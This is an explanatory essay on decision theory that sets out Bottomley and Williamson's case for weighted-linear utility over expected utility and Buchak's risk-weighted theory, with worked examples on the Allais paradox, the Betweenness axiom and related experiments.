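# Christopher Bottomley on rational risk aversion and weighted-linear utility

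## The article and the dispute about risk that it enters

Christopher Bottomley and Timothy Luke Williamson's *Rational risk-aversion* (2024), subtitled "Good things come to those who weight", is an article in decision theory, the study of how a person should choose when the results are uncertain. It appears in the journal *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, volume 108, pages 697 to 725. One library catalogue dates publication to 2023 and another dates the journal issue to May 2024, which is probably why some later works cite it as a 2023 paper. The philosophy index PhilPapers lists Bottomley at Princeton and Williamson at Oxford. Williamson now teaches at Columbia, according to Williamson's faculty page.

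Bottomley and Williamson argue that no existing theory of rational choice handles risk adequately. They reject both expected utility theory, the standard view, and Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, the best-known philosophical alternative. They instead defend weighted-linear utility theory, which they reinterpret as an account of how people ought to choose. Their argument is about which preferences are rational, so evidence about how people actually choose bears on it only indirectly.

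### Expected utility and two kinds of caution

A lottery, in this literature, is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a utility is a number for how good an outcome is. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of its utilities, weighted by probability:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Buchak's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), uses the example of a lottery with a 50% chance of $100, a 30% chance of $300 and a 20% chance of $200. If utility equals the dollar amount, the lottery's expected utility is 50 + 90 + 40 = 180. Expected utility theory holds that a rational person ranks lotteries by their expected utility, and so would be indifferent between this one and a sure $180.

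Decision theorists disagree about what utility measures. On one view, utility is constructed from a person's choices. Stefánsson and Bradley (2019), in *What Is Risk Aversion?*, describe the method, which goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C. We set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, then find the chance of A, with C otherwise, that the person considers exactly as good as B for certain. If that chance is 3/4, then u(B) = 3/4. This method assumes that people are not averse to risk in utility, so it cannot show that anyone is. On the other view, which the rest of this discussion adopts, utility is how strongly the chooser values an outcome, and it exists before any lottery comes up. That view leaves open whether someone may be averse to risk in utility.

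In *Risk and Tradeoffs* (2014), Buchak uses two characters to distinguish the two sources of caution. Alice and Bob would both rather have $50 than a coin flip between $0 and $100. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob values the second $50 as much as the first, but would rather guarantee himself $50 than risk ending up with nothing.

Expected utility theory can explain Alice's preference, which requires u($50) − u($0) to be larger than u($100) − u($50). This holds because money has diminishing utility for her. Bob's utilities for $0, $50 and $100 are evenly spaced, so the coin flip has the same expected utility as the sure $50, and according to the theory he ought to be indifferent. The theory can represent his choice only by giving him a utility curve like Alice's, which misrepresents his values. Diminishing utility can also be mistaken for risk aversion.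 Stefánsson and Bradley retell Bengt Hansson's story of a professional gambler who won't swap his one copy of a favourite book for an even chance of three copies or none. A decision analyst concludes that he is risk averse, but the gambler replies that risk doesn't bother him at all and he just has no use for extra copies.

We can isolate Bob's attitude to risk by stating the payoffs in utility. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) compare a coin flip that wins 10 or loses 1 with one that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Both have an expected utility of 4.5, so expected utility theory requires indifference between them. Diminishing utility cannot justify preferring the first, because the payoffs already account for it.

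A defender of expected utility might doubt that Bob can know his own utilities so well, but Buchak also reports a result by the economist Matthew Rabin that doesn't rely on introspection. It concerns someone who, at every level of wealth, refuses a coin flip between losing $100 and gaining $110. If diminishing utility alone explains this, a dollar must lose more than an eleventh of its value to this person with every additional $210 of wealth. These losses compound, so any further gain, however large, is worth less than 2,310 times the value of the next dollar. Rabin proved that such a person must refuse a coin flip between losing $1,000 and gaining any sum. A weaker premise also has implausible consequences. Someone who refuses to risk $100 for $105 only while their lifetime wealth is below $350,000 must still, at $340,000, turn down an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670. Practically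 nobody has such preferences, so diminishing utility can't fully explain everyday caution. Rabin suspected that part of the explanation was loss aversion, the tendency to mind losses more than equal gains, so the theorem does not by itself favour Buchak's theory or anyone else's.

### Independence and the Allais choices

Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that a person whose preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms ranks them by expected utility, for some assignment of utilities. Three of the axioms require that the person can compare any two lotteries and that the preferences contain no cycles and no sudden jumps. The dispute about risk is mostly over the fourth, Independence, which requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes which is preferred. Formally, for lotteries L, M and N and any probability p above zero, L is at least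 as good as M exactly when a p chance of L (with N otherwise) is at least as good as a p chance of M (with N otherwise).

The axiom has an obvious appeal. If N comes up, it comes up whichever option the person took, so it seems to give no reason for taking one over the other. But in 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices in which many people violate it. A draw from 100 numbered tickets settles the prize:

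| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

The first choice is between A, a certain $1 million, and B, which has an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between C, an 11% chance of $1 million, and D, a 10% chance of $5 million. People commonly choose A over B and D over C. In Buchak's explanation, a person choosing between C and D will probably get nothing either way, and the odds of winning are nearly the same, so they choose the bigger prize. When choosing between A and B, they can get $1 million for certain, and the chance of $5 million doesn't make up for the risk of ending up with nothing.

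No assignment of utilities yields both preferences. Choosing A over B requires

u($1m) > 0.89u($1m) + 0.10u($5m) + 0.01u($0),

and subtracting 0.89u($1m) from both sides leaves

0.11u($1m) > 0.10u($5m) + 0.01u($0).

Choosing D over C requires

0.10u($5m) + 0.90u($0) > 0.11u($1m) + 0.89u($0),

and subtracting 0.89u($0) from both sides leaves

0.10u($5m) + 0.01u($0) > 0.11u($1m).

The two results contradict each other whatever the utilities are and whichever view of utility one holds. In the table, A is identical to C and B is identical to D on tickets 1 to 11. On tickets 12 to 100, A pays the same as B, and C pays the same as D, though the amount differs between the two pairs. Independence therefore requires that anyone who prefers A to B also prefer C to D.

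Clatterbuck and colleagues note that theorists still use Allais's choices as a benchmark for theories of risk, and cite both Buchak and Bottomley and Williamson as examples. It is less clear than it once seemed how many people choose this way. In *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) study a closely related pattern, the common ratio effect. A person showing this effect chooses a sure payment over a larger payment that is likely but not certain, then switches to the larger one when the experimenter scales down both probabilities by the same factor. A 2023 survey of 143 experimental studies found that 78% had results consistent with the effect.

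In 2024 McGranaghan and colleagues objected that random error could create the same pattern among people who maximize expected utility. Scaling down the probabilities brings the two options closer together in expected utility, so errors become more frequent and choices drift towards an even split. If most people took the sure payment at first, this drift looks like a move towards the gamble. When they asked people to value the lotteries instead of choosing between them, they found no systematic effect. Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that the valuation tests have biases of their own. They prefer a stricter test on choices, which counts the effect only where people choose the sure payment more than half the time in the first choice and less than half the time in the second. By that test 41% of the 143 studies show the effect and 7% show its reverse. In McGranaghan and colleagues' own data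 both figures are 10%. So the pattern looks real, but it depends a good deal on which prizes and probabilities the experimenters pick. For Bottomley and Williamson the important question is whether a person who chooses like this is making a mistake, which can't be settled by how common the pattern is.

Some defenders of expected utility say that preferring A to B and D to C is a mistake. Others redescribe the outcomes. They say that winning nothing after turning down a sure million is worse than just winning nothing, because it comes with regret. This removes the contradiction if the regret is strong enough. Suppose, for example, that u($0) is 0, u($1m) is 1 and u($5m) is 1.5. D then beats C, by 0.15 to 0.11, but A beats B only if "nothing, with regret" has a utility below −4. With these utilities, the regret must lower utility by more than four times as much as winning $1m raises it. Some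 people may feel regret that strongly. A more general worry, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to James Dreier, is that if theorists may distinguish outcomes more finely whenever a preference violates the axioms, the axioms exclude nothing.

### Buchak's risk function

Buchak thinks that the Allais preferences are rational as they stand and that expected utility theory leaves out an aspect of people's attitudes to risk. Two people can agree on how good and how likely each outcome is, yet one may give priority to a decent minimum and the other to the chance of something very good. Expected utility theory requires everyone to weigh these considerations in the same way, whereas Buchak lets each person decide and represents the decision with a risk function, r.

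For a lottery with a worse outcome x₁ and a better outcome x₂ of probability p, the formula is

REU = u(x₁) + r(p)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)].

The person counts the worse outcome in full, since they will do at least that well, and then adds the possible improvement multiplied by r(p), whereas expected utility theory would multiply it by p. The function r never decreases, and it runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p² and utility equals the amount, a 50% chance of 100, with nothing otherwise, is worth 0 + (0.5)² × 100 = 25, while its expected utility is 50. The theory therefore allows Bob to value every dollar equally and still prefer the sure $50.

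With more outcomes, the person ranks them from worst to best and climbs the list, multiplying each step up by r of the probability of getting at least that far:

REU = u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)],

where Pᵢ is the probability of doing at least as well as xᵢ. Take a lottery that pays $1 with probability ½, $2 with probability ¼ and $4 with probability ¼. With the same r, and utility again equal to the amount, its value is 1 + ¼ × 1 + 1/16 × 2 = 1.375, against an expected utility of 2. If r(p) = p, the formula reduces to expected utility. If r is zero everywhere short of certainty, the person looks only at the worst outcome. And because r never decreases, shifting probability from a worse outcome to a better one never makes a lottery worse, a requirement that theorists call stochastic dominance.

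The squared function can produce the Allais preferences. Let the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million be 0, 1 and 2. A is worth 1 and B is worth (0.99)² + (0.10)² = 0.9901, so A is preferred. C is worth (0.11)² = 0.0121 and D is worth (0.10)² × 2 = 0.02, so D is preferred. This happens because a percentage point counts for more near certainty. Raising the chance of winning something from 99% to 100% increases r by 0.0199, while raising it from 10% to 11% increases r by only 0.0021. With this r, the Allais preferences also require some diminishing utility of money. If $5 million had five times the utility of $1 million, B would be worth 1.0201 and would be preferred to A.

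Buchak's theory has to give up Independence, and much of the criticism has come from people who want to keep it. Richard Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs argue that only expected utility maximizers are rational. Buchak rejects this claim in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*. The most discussed objection is that people who violate Independence can make a plan and then prefer to abandon it partway through, though they have learned nothing they hadn't allowed for. Stefánsson and Bradley object instead that a separate risk function makes attitudes to risk look wholly unlike desires, when in their view such attitudes are desires about how chances are distributed.

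### What Bottomley and Williamson object to

Like Buchak, Bottomley and Williamson object to expected utility theory, first because it is "overly restrictive" and prohibits a range of reasonable preferences. But they don't think Buchak's theory is the right way to allow those preferences, because it violates Betweenness, the axiom that if you are indifferent between two options, you are also indifferent to randomizing over them. They find this axiom compelling as a constraint on rational preference and say that philosophers have overlooked it.

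Their remaining complaint is that neither theory allows stakes-sensitive risk attitudes, on which risk matters more, or less, as the amounts at stake grow. Under the squared risk function, for example, an even chance of 100 units of utility is worth 25, and an even chance of 100 million units is worth 25 million. The gamble is worth a quarter of the prize, whatever the prize's size. Expected utility theory fixes the fraction at a half. If someone happily gambles for loose change but becomes cautious when millions are at stake, the diminishing utility of money can explain some of that caution. But neither theory can represent any remaining caution about utility itself that grows with the stakes. Weighted-linear utility theory can, because it attaches the extra weight to the outcomes themselves. Laura Duffy's report for Rethink Priorities, *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*,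 applies the theory to charitable giving. It contrasts the theory on this point with a model based on Buchak's, which gives the extra weight to whichever outcomes rank lowest, however bad or mild they are.

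## Betweenness and the case against Buchak's theory

Betweenness concerns gambles that let chance decide between two lotteries, L and M. If you are indifferent between L and M, you must also be indifferent between either of them and a gamble that gives you L with probability p and M otherwise, for any p. If you prefer L to M, any such gamble must rank between them, which is where the name comes from.

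Independence entails Betweenness. Suppose L and M are equally good, and mix each with M, keeping a p chance of the original lottery. The first mixture gives a p chance of L and M otherwise, and the second is just M. By Independence the two are equally good, so the mixture of L and M is as good as M, as Betweenness requires. Betweenness doesn't entail Independence, because it only covers mixtures of the two options with each other. Burghart, Epper and Fehr (2014), in *The Two Faces of Independence*, prove that Independence is equivalent to Betweenness plus Homotheticity, the axiom about mixing with the worst outcome. So a person can keep Betweenness, give up Homotheticity and still make Allais's choices.

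### The coin flip

Buchak's theory violates Betweenness whenever the risk function is strictly convex, which means that it curves upwards as r(p) = p² does. With that function, a 50% chance of 100 units of utility, and nothing otherwise, is worth 25, exactly as much as 25 for certain. Now let a fair coin decide between the two. The person has a 25% chance of 100, a 50% chance of 25 and a 25% chance of nothing, so

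REU = 0 + (0.75)² × 25 + (0.25)² × 75 = 14.0625 + 4.6875 = 18.75.

The flip is worth a quarter less than either option, and the result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Buchak's formula multiplies each increase in value from one outcome to the next by r of the probability of getting at least the better outcome. A fair flip between two options averages their probabilities. The chance of getting at least 25 is 1 with the sure option and 0.5 with the gamble, so it is 0.75 with the flip. When r curves upwards, r of an average is lower than the average of the r values. Here r(0.75) is 0.5625, while the average of r(1) and r(0.5) is 0.625. The same loss occurs at every step where the options' probabilities differ, so the flip is always worth less than either option.

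The case for the axiom that Bottomley and Williamson find so compelling can be reconstructed as follows, in words that are not theirs:

1. If you are indifferent between L and M, neither is better for you than the other.
2. The coin only settles which of the two you get.
3. So the flip is neither better nor worse than they are.

A defender of Buchak will attack the second premise. Flipping the coin also creates a new lottery with its own spread of outcomes, and a risk-averse person cares about that spread. Someone with a sure 25 loses that guarantee by flipping. Buchak makes the general point in replying to Briggs. How much a part of a gamble contributes depends on the rest of the gamble, so assuming that parts of equal value are interchangeable begs the question. Buchak does show that people can assess two parts separately if every outcome in one is at least as good as every outcome in the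 other. But two different lotteries of equal value can't meet this condition, because their outcomes must overlap or one lottery would be better.

Defending the theory in this way means accepting some odd choices. If the person is offered 19 for certain instead of the flip, they must take the 19, even though they know they will hold something they value at 25 however the coin lands. They would give up as much as 6.25 units to stop a coin from deciding something they have no preference about.

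Betweenness also rules out valuing certainty in itself, which some people who think carefully about risk do seem to do. If a sure 25 and a gamble are equally good, the axiom requires that a 99% chance of 25 and a 1% chance of the gamble be just as good, even though the 25 is no longer guaranteed.

The argument may also prove too much. If all that mattered about an option inside a larger lottery were its value, you could swap L for the equally good M inside any lottery. That is Independence, which Bottomley and Williamson reject, so they need a reason to stop at Betweenness. A plausible one is that the result of a coin flip between equally good options doesn't matter, because you are equally well placed either way. If the third lottery is better or worse than L and M, the result does matter, and a person's attitude to risk may then favour L over M. This seems a principled place to stop, but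 someone who thinks that risk depends entirely on the final outcomes won't accept that the result of the coin flip doesn't matter.

### Doody's two doors

In the example above, the sure 25 and the gamble have very different spreads, which helps the defender of Buchak. *Risk-taking and tie-breaking* (Doody 2023) gives an example without this advantage. The horse Easy Street has a 25% chance of winning. A bet on her pays 4 if she wins and 2 if she loses, and a bet against her pays 3 if she loses and 1 if she wins. Both bets have an expected utility of 2.5. With the squared risk function, each bet is worth 2.125, but a coin flip between them is worth 2.03125.

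If the flip is worse, it ought to be riskier in some recognisable way. But its variance, the average squared distance of the outcomes from their mean, is 0.75, the same as for each bet. Nor is it riskier by the definition Buchak uses for risk aversion, on which a riskier gamble keeps the same mean but moves value towards the extremes. If we count only the variation below the mean, the flip's figure is 0.375, exactly halfway between the bets' 0.1875 and 0.5625. The flip does have a wider range, from 1 to 4, but as Doody points out, a gamble can have a wide range because of a few very unlikely outcomes and still be fairly safe. The defender can still say that the flip loses the guaranteed 2 that comes with backing Easy Street. Caring about that guarantee is coherent, but not everyone would call it risk aversion.

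Doody then imagines Reu, who follows Buchak's theory with the squared function and values every dollar equally. If she opens Door #1, she can choose a ticket for either bet or $2.125 in cash. If she opens Door #2, she gets $2.0625. Reu prefers each of the three prizes behind Door #1 to the $2.0625. But she is indifferent among the three, so she may expect to pick each with equal probability, and that lottery is worth only $2.00 to her. She therefore opens Door #2. Doody considers this irrational, since a person who prefers every dish at one restaurant to every dish at another shouldn't prefer going to the second.

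Reu could decide in stages instead. Suppose she first considers whether to take the ticket for Easy Street or eliminate it. If she eliminates it, she faces a toss-up between the other two prizes, worth about $1.98 to her, so she takes the ticket. By the same reasoning, she would take the other ticket or the cash if she considered it first. She could also compare two prizes and then compare the winner with the third. This procedure is worth about $2.08 or $2.03 to her, depending on which prize is left out of the first comparison. Whether Door #1 beats Door #2 can therefore depend on the order in which she considers prizes she likes equally.

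Doody considers several ways to avoid this problem. Perhaps Reu should use the procedure she values most, elimination, but then she must choose among three equally good orders of elimination, which raises the same problem. Or perhaps there is no fact about what she ought to do. That would be tolerable if such cases were rare, but they can arise whenever someone is indifferent between risky gambles. Finally, she could choose a whole plan now and stick to it, a policy called resolute choice. Doody objects that this would remove what makes Buchak's theory distinctive, citing Johanna Thoma's 2019 argument that resolute followers of the theory end up choosing almost exactly as expected utility theory recommends.

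That seems to overstate how demanding resolute choice is in Reu's case. Resolute choice is demanding because it can require people to act against their later preferences, but Reu has no later preference to resist. She can decide to take the cash, then open Door #1 and take it. But this only helps when she gets to break the tie herself. If the racetrack hands out one of the two tickets at random, her plans change nothing, and she still values the random ticket below either one. So the violation of Betweenness is the harder problem to resolve. Anyone who satisfies the axiom values all these procedures exactly as much as the prizes. Doody doesn't, however, propose a replacement for Buchak's theory.

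### Plans that come apart

The older objection about consistency over time does not depend on ties. Briggs's version, which Buchak answers, uses the first Allais choice. Let nothing, $1 million and $5 million again have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, so that Reu values A at 1 and B at 0.9901. Before choosing, she can learn whether the ticket is among 1–11 or 12–100, and she gets a bonus worth 0.005 for listening. If it is among 1–11, A is a sure 1 and B is a 10/11 chance of 2, which she values at about 1.65, so she will choose B. If it is among 12–100, A and B pay the same. She can therefore foresee that listening amounts to getting B with the bonus, which she values in advance at 0.9951. So she refuses the information and takes A without the bonus, even though she could have had A with the bonus by listening and then choosing A.

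Buchak replies that the objection mixes two pictures of what a person is. On the first, a person is a series of momentary selves, each of which makes its own decision and can only predict what later selves will do. No single self could choose A with the bonus, so that outcome was never available to Reu. Her selves are like two players in a game who each do the best they can, given what the other will do, and end up with a result that both like less than another possible result. On the standard view, neither player is irrational. On the second picture, a person lasts through time and chooses whole plans, so Reu can be resolute, collect the bonus and keep A.

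Buchak admits that a follower of the theory can't both treat later choices as fixed predictions and hold that norms of rationality apply to the person over time. Buchak leaves the choice between these two views open, but suggests that resolute choice, the option Thoma's argument threatens, may be better if the moments of one life are more closely united than separate people are.

The preferences in the example also violate Betweenness. Option B is an 89% chance of $1 million and an 11% chance of a gamble that pays $5 million with probability 10/11. The Reu of a sure million is 1 and that of the gamble is about 1.65, but the Reu of the mixture is 0.9901, which is lower than both. Someone who satisfies Betweenness and prefers A to B must also prefer the sure million to the gamble, so Briggs's trap can't work on them.

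In the second Allais choice, someone with the Allais preferences prefers D to C. But if they learn that the ticket is among 1–11, C becomes the sure million and D becomes the gamble, and they now want C. They might even turn down a small bonus to avoid finding out. Bottomley and Williamson therefore do better than Buchak on ties and on Briggs's example, but they still need to answer the general objection about plans, and the two replies open to them are much the same as Buchak's.

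### Infinite weights

Philosophers are still extending Buchak's approach. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, starts from Buchak's idea that improving any possible outcome should make a gamble better. Maximin, the rule of looking only at the worst outcome, violates this because it ignores improvements to any other outcome. Easwaran lets the risk function rise to infinity instead of stopping at 1, as r(p) = −log(1 − p) does. Any difference in the worst outcome then decides the comparison, but when the worst outcomes are equal, the others still count. The resulting rule satisfies stochastic dominance and all of Buchak's axioms except the two that prevent any outcome from having infinite weight.

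Easwaran compares an even chance of 2 or 0 with a lottery that gives equal chances of 2, x and 0. An expected utility maximizer is indifferent when x is 1. With the logarithmic function, the two are equally good when x is about 0.83, each worth about 1.386. A coin flip between them is worth only about 1.357. The extension allows extreme caution without violating stochastic dominance, but it still conflicts with Betweenness.

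### Experiments on mixtures

Feldman and Rehbeck (2022) tested directly whether people like to mix lotteries in *Revealing a preference for mixtures*. They gave 144 students at the University of California, San Diego, 79 tasks with prizes of $2, $10 and $30. In each task, the student moved a slider between two lotteries in steps of one percentage point, and a pie chart showed the resulting chances. One randomly selected decision determined each student's payment. A person who satisfies Betweenness should choose one end of the slider unless they are indifferent among all its positions. A person with a convex risk function dislikes mixtures, so they should also choose an end.

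Yet 136 of the 144 students showed some preference for mixing, and only one student's choices fitted expected utility. Indifference could explain an occasional mixture, but across the group, students chose mixtures in all 79 tasks. The slider always started in the middle, which might have encouraged mixing. Feldman and Rehbeck therefore compared the real choices with simulated choices scattered around the midpoint, and found that the real ones came closer to a well-defined preference. The results are a problem for Betweenness as a description of behaviour, but equally for the squared risk function, which predicts departures from Betweenness in the opposite direction.

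Camerer and Ho (1994), in *Violations of the Betweenness Axiom and Nonlinearity in Probability*, also found widespread violations, but these were less systematic when they presented the mixture as a lottery over lotteries. This matters for the coin argument, which concerns people who can see that the flip leads to one of two equally good options. Feldman and Rehbeck showed participants only the final chances, in a pie chart.

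Such results cannot establish that violating Betweenness is rational, because people also make choices that almost nobody defends. The experiment in *Randomization preference and the reversal of order axiom* (2026) found a strong preference for randomizing, but its participants also substantially violated stochastic dominance. A more relevant test is whether people stand by their choices once they understand the axiom. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes a method that Nielsen and Rehbeck introduced in 2022. Participants first say whether they endorse an axiom stated in abstract terms, then see where their own choices conflict with it, and may revise either the endorsement or the choices. If most people revised their choices to fit Betweenness, that would support Bottomley and Williamson's view that the axiom is compelling. A defender of Buchak could still say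 that those people had overlooked the guarantee they were giving up.

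## Weighted-linear utility theory: how it works and what it costs

Weighted-linear utility theory satisfies Betweenness without requiring Independence. Like expected utility theory, it values a lottery at an average of its utilities. But each outcome counts in proportion to its probability multiplied by a further weight, w(x), which is always above zero:

V = [p₁w(x₁)u(x₁) + … + pₙw(xₙ)u(xₙ)] / [p₁w(x₁) + … + pₙw(xₙ)]

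Suppose winning nothing has a weight of 1 and winning 100 has a weight of 0.5. A 50% chance of winning 100 is then worth 25/0.75, or about 33.3. Only the ratios between the weights matter. If all the weights are equal, the formula gives expected utility. An outcome has the same weight in every lottery, unlike in Buchak's theory.

In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, Lederman (2024) credits the theory to the economist Soo Hong Chew, who presented it in 1979 as "alpha-nu choice theory". Chew applied it to the Allais paradox and to measuring income inequality in a 1983 paper in *Econometrica*. Peter Fishburn, a mathematician who worked on decision theory, developed it further during the 1980s. Economists often call it weighted expected utility. Bottomley and Williamson call their reading of it a "novel normative interpretation". A natural way to understand w(x) is as the importance the chooser gives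 to the possibility of x, beyond its likelihood. A cautious person would then give bad outcomes larger weights than good ones.

### Why it satisfies Betweenness

Multiplying both sides of the formula by the denominator and rearranging shows that V = v exactly when

p₁w(x₁)(u(x₁) − v) + … + pₙw(xₙ)(u(xₙ) − v) = 0.

So v is the value at which the weighted shortfalls below it cancel the weighted gains above it. Suppose L and M are both worth v. Then the weighted gains and shortfalls, measured from v, sum to zero for each. For a mixture that gives L with probability q and M otherwise, the sum is q times L's sum plus (1 − q) times M's. This is also zero, so the mixture is worth v too.

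If L is better than M, then L's sum at M's value is positive and M's is zero. The mixture's sum is therefore positive, so the mixture is better than M. The same calculation at L's value shows that the mixture is worse than L.

Lin (2026) describes the geometry in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*. If we plot every lottery over three prizes as a point in a triangle, equally good lotteries lie on a straight line. Expected utility theory requires these lines to be parallel, while Betweenness only requires them to be straight. Allowing the lines to have different slopes makes it possible to accommodate Allais's choices.

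### The Allais preferences and the meaning of the weights

Let nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 1.2 and weights of 3, 1 and 1. The sure million, A, is worth 1. For the other options,

B = (0.89 + 0.10 × 1.2) / (0.89 + 0.10 + 0.01 × 3) = 1.01/1.02 ≈ 0.990

C = 0.11 / (0.11 + 0.89 × 3) = 0.11/2.78 ≈ 0.040

D = (0.10 × 1.2) / (0.10 + 0.90 × 3) = 0.12/2.80 ≈ 0.043.

The person therefore prefers A to B and D to C. With the same utilities, an expected utility maximizer would choose B and D. The extra weight on getting nothing reverses the first choice because only B risks that outcome, but it doesn't reverse the second because C and D both carry a large risk of it.

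Given these utilities, any weight above 2 on getting nothing would be enough. If $5 million had a utility of 2, as in the earlier illustration of Buchak's theory, the weight would have to be above 10. The more slowly the marginal value of money diminishes, the larger the weights the theory needs.

This person's choices can't show that they care three times as much about the possibility of nothing as about the other outcomes. Utilities of 0, 15/16 and 1 with weights of 1, 8/9 and 1 produce exactly the same ranking of every lottery over these prizes, and on this description getting nothing has the same weight as getting $5 million. Lin uses this freedom to set the weights of the best and worst prizes to 1, after which a person's preferences fix all the other numbers. Economists can adopt such a convention for convenience. But if w is supposed to represent a person's real attitude to risk, something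 other than choices between lotteries must settle how strongly the person values each outcome.

In *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*, Neth raises a related problem about advice. A decision theory can advise someone who breaks its rules only if we can find out that person's probabilities and utilities without assuming that they follow the rules. Neth notes that Bottomley and Williamson's theory faces this problem too, and may require knowledge of further functions. Neth's solution infers probabilities from simple two-outcome bets, by assuming roughly that people would rather have the better prize depend on the more probable event. People with weighted-linear preferences do bet this way, so the method should work for them, but it doesn't reveal their utilities or weights.

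### Caution that grows with the stakes

Suppose that utility equals x, that nothing is the worst outcome, and that w(x) = 10/(10 + √x). The weight falls from 1 for nothing to 0.5 for 100 and about 0.09 for 10,000. A 50% chance of x, with nothing otherwise, is worth a fraction 10/(20 + √x) of the prize. The table compares this with Buchak's theory and with an expected utility maximizer who uses a curved function of x:

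| Prize | Weighted-linear, w(x) = 10/(10 + √x) | Buchak, r(p) = p² | Expected utility, using x/(100 + x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.6% | 25% | 49.8% |
| 100 | 33.3% | 25% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 8.3% | 25% | 1.0% |

Each figure is the sure amount that the person considers as good as the gamble, as a percentage of the prize.

Not every theory that satisfies Betweenness can do this. Lin also discusses Faruk Gul's theory of disappointment aversion (1991), which satisfies Betweenness and allows the Allais preferences. Gul's theory discounts outcomes that are better than the lottery's overall value, to a degree set by one number, β. If β is 1, a 50% chance of a prize is worth a third of the prize, whatever its size. If rational people may grow more cautious as the stakes rise, that is a reason to prefer weighted-linear utility to Gul's theory as well as to Buchak's.

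The last column of the table contains the orthodox reply, which is that people who maximize the average of a suitably curved function also become more cautious as the stakes rise. For some weights, the two theories rank every lottery the same way. For example, weighted-linear utility with w(x) = 100/(100 + x) matches expected utility with the function U(x) = x/(100 + x), which never reaches 1. This is because w(x) equals 1 − U(x) and w(x) × x equals 100 × U(x), so V rises whenever the average of U rises. In such cases the new theory only redescribes the old one, because no choice could reveal which of the two a person follows.

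Bottomley and Williamson can answer that U isn't this person's utility. In the example, x already measures how strongly the person values each outcome, so a curved function of x must represent something else. This answer assumes that strength of value is independent of attitudes to risk. Cibinel (2024), in *Welfare and autonomy under risk*, defends a similar assumption about welfare. Suppose you care only about how well off someone is, and you know they are in pain. You could learn either that they are risk-seeking and in more pain, or that they are risk-averse and in less. If attitudes to risk helped to determine welfare, there should be some such cases where you wouldn't mind which you learned. Yet it seems you should always hope for less pain. Cibinel doesn't consider the argument conclusive.

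Even if Bottomley and Williamson's complaint about stakes succeeds, it doesn't settle the dispute. Cibinel lists orthodox decision theory, along with Buchak's theory and Bottomley and Williamson's, among the theories that allow people to be averse to risk in welfare. On this view, an orthodox chooser can maximize the average of a curved function of welfare, and so can be as sensitive to the stakes as they like. The complaint therefore works only against the stricter view that a rational person averages the strengths of value themselves. Against the looser view, Bottomley and Williamson need preferences that no curved function can represent, namely those that violate Independence.

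### Giving up Homotheticity

The weights 10/(10 + √x) produce such preferences. A sure 33.3 is as good as a 50% chance of 100. Mixing each with a 90% chance of nothing gives a 10% chance of 33.3, worth 2.19, and a 5% chance of 100, worth 2.56. Homotheticity requires these to be equally good, because the original options were equally good and each was mixed with the worst outcome in the same proportion.

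This happens because a mixture's value is an average of its parts' values, with each part counted in proportion to its chance multiplied by its average weight. The sure 33.3 has a weight of about 0.63. The gamble has an average weight of 0.75, because it has a half chance of yielding nothing, which has a weight of 1. The gamble therefore raises the mixture's value further above zero than the sure 33.3 does, even though the two are equally good. Betweenness still holds because the weights make no difference when both parts of a mixture have the same value.

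This is the common ratio effect from the experiments on Allais-style choices, so someone who finds those choices reasonable may not consider it a drawback. But it makes plans unstable, as the Allais preferences do. With these weights, someone who has a 10% chance of getting a choice between a sure 34 and a 50% chance of 100 will plan to take the gamble, since a 10% chance of 34 is worth only 2.23. If they get the choice, they will prefer the 34. Rethink Priorities compared the axioms that different theories abandon and found it very unclear whether giving up Homotheticity is worse than ignoring tiny probabilities, which makes preferences jump at a threshold.

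Lederman's puzzle about incomplete preferences illustrates another consequence of Independence that does not follow from Betweenness. Mira likes marbles and matchsticks, but she has no preference between what she owns and a trade that gives her four of either kind and takes away two of the other. She isn't indifferent either, since she would still have no preference if the trade were slightly better. A coin flip between the two possible trades would give her, on average, one more of each. If Mira is neutral about risk when only one kind of object is at stake, Independence implies that she prefers the flip to what she has, even though she prefers neither of its results to what she has.

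The proof starts with two gambles, one with an equal chance of winning or losing four matchsticks and the other with the same chances for marbles. Mira considers each exactly as good as what she owns, so by Betweenness she should consider a coin flip between them equally good. A later step replaces parts of a larger gamble with equally good alternatives, but Mira can't compare the rest of the gamble with them. Betweenness doesn't permit that step, so someone who accepts only Betweenness can resist the conclusion.

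Lederman adds that Chew's theory doesn't require people to be able to rank all outcomes, whereas Buchak's theory uses each outcome's rank and so may not apply to Mira. But Lederman doubts that theories of risk aversion can solve the puzzle. Defenders of these theories usually say that people may violate Independence, not that they must, and Mira isn't averse to risk. Lederman also doesn't know whether Betweenness is consistent with the rest of the theory the paper proposes for people like her.

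### Keeping stochastic dominance

Buchak's theory always satisfies stochastic dominance, but weighted-linear utility theory does so only if the weights meet an extra condition. If a lottery is worth v, shifting some probability from an outcome y to a better outcome z makes the lottery worse when w(z)(u(z) − v) is less than w(y)(u(y) − v). So w(x)(u(x) − v) must never fall as u(x) rises, for every value v that a lottery can have. Lin states an equivalent condition.

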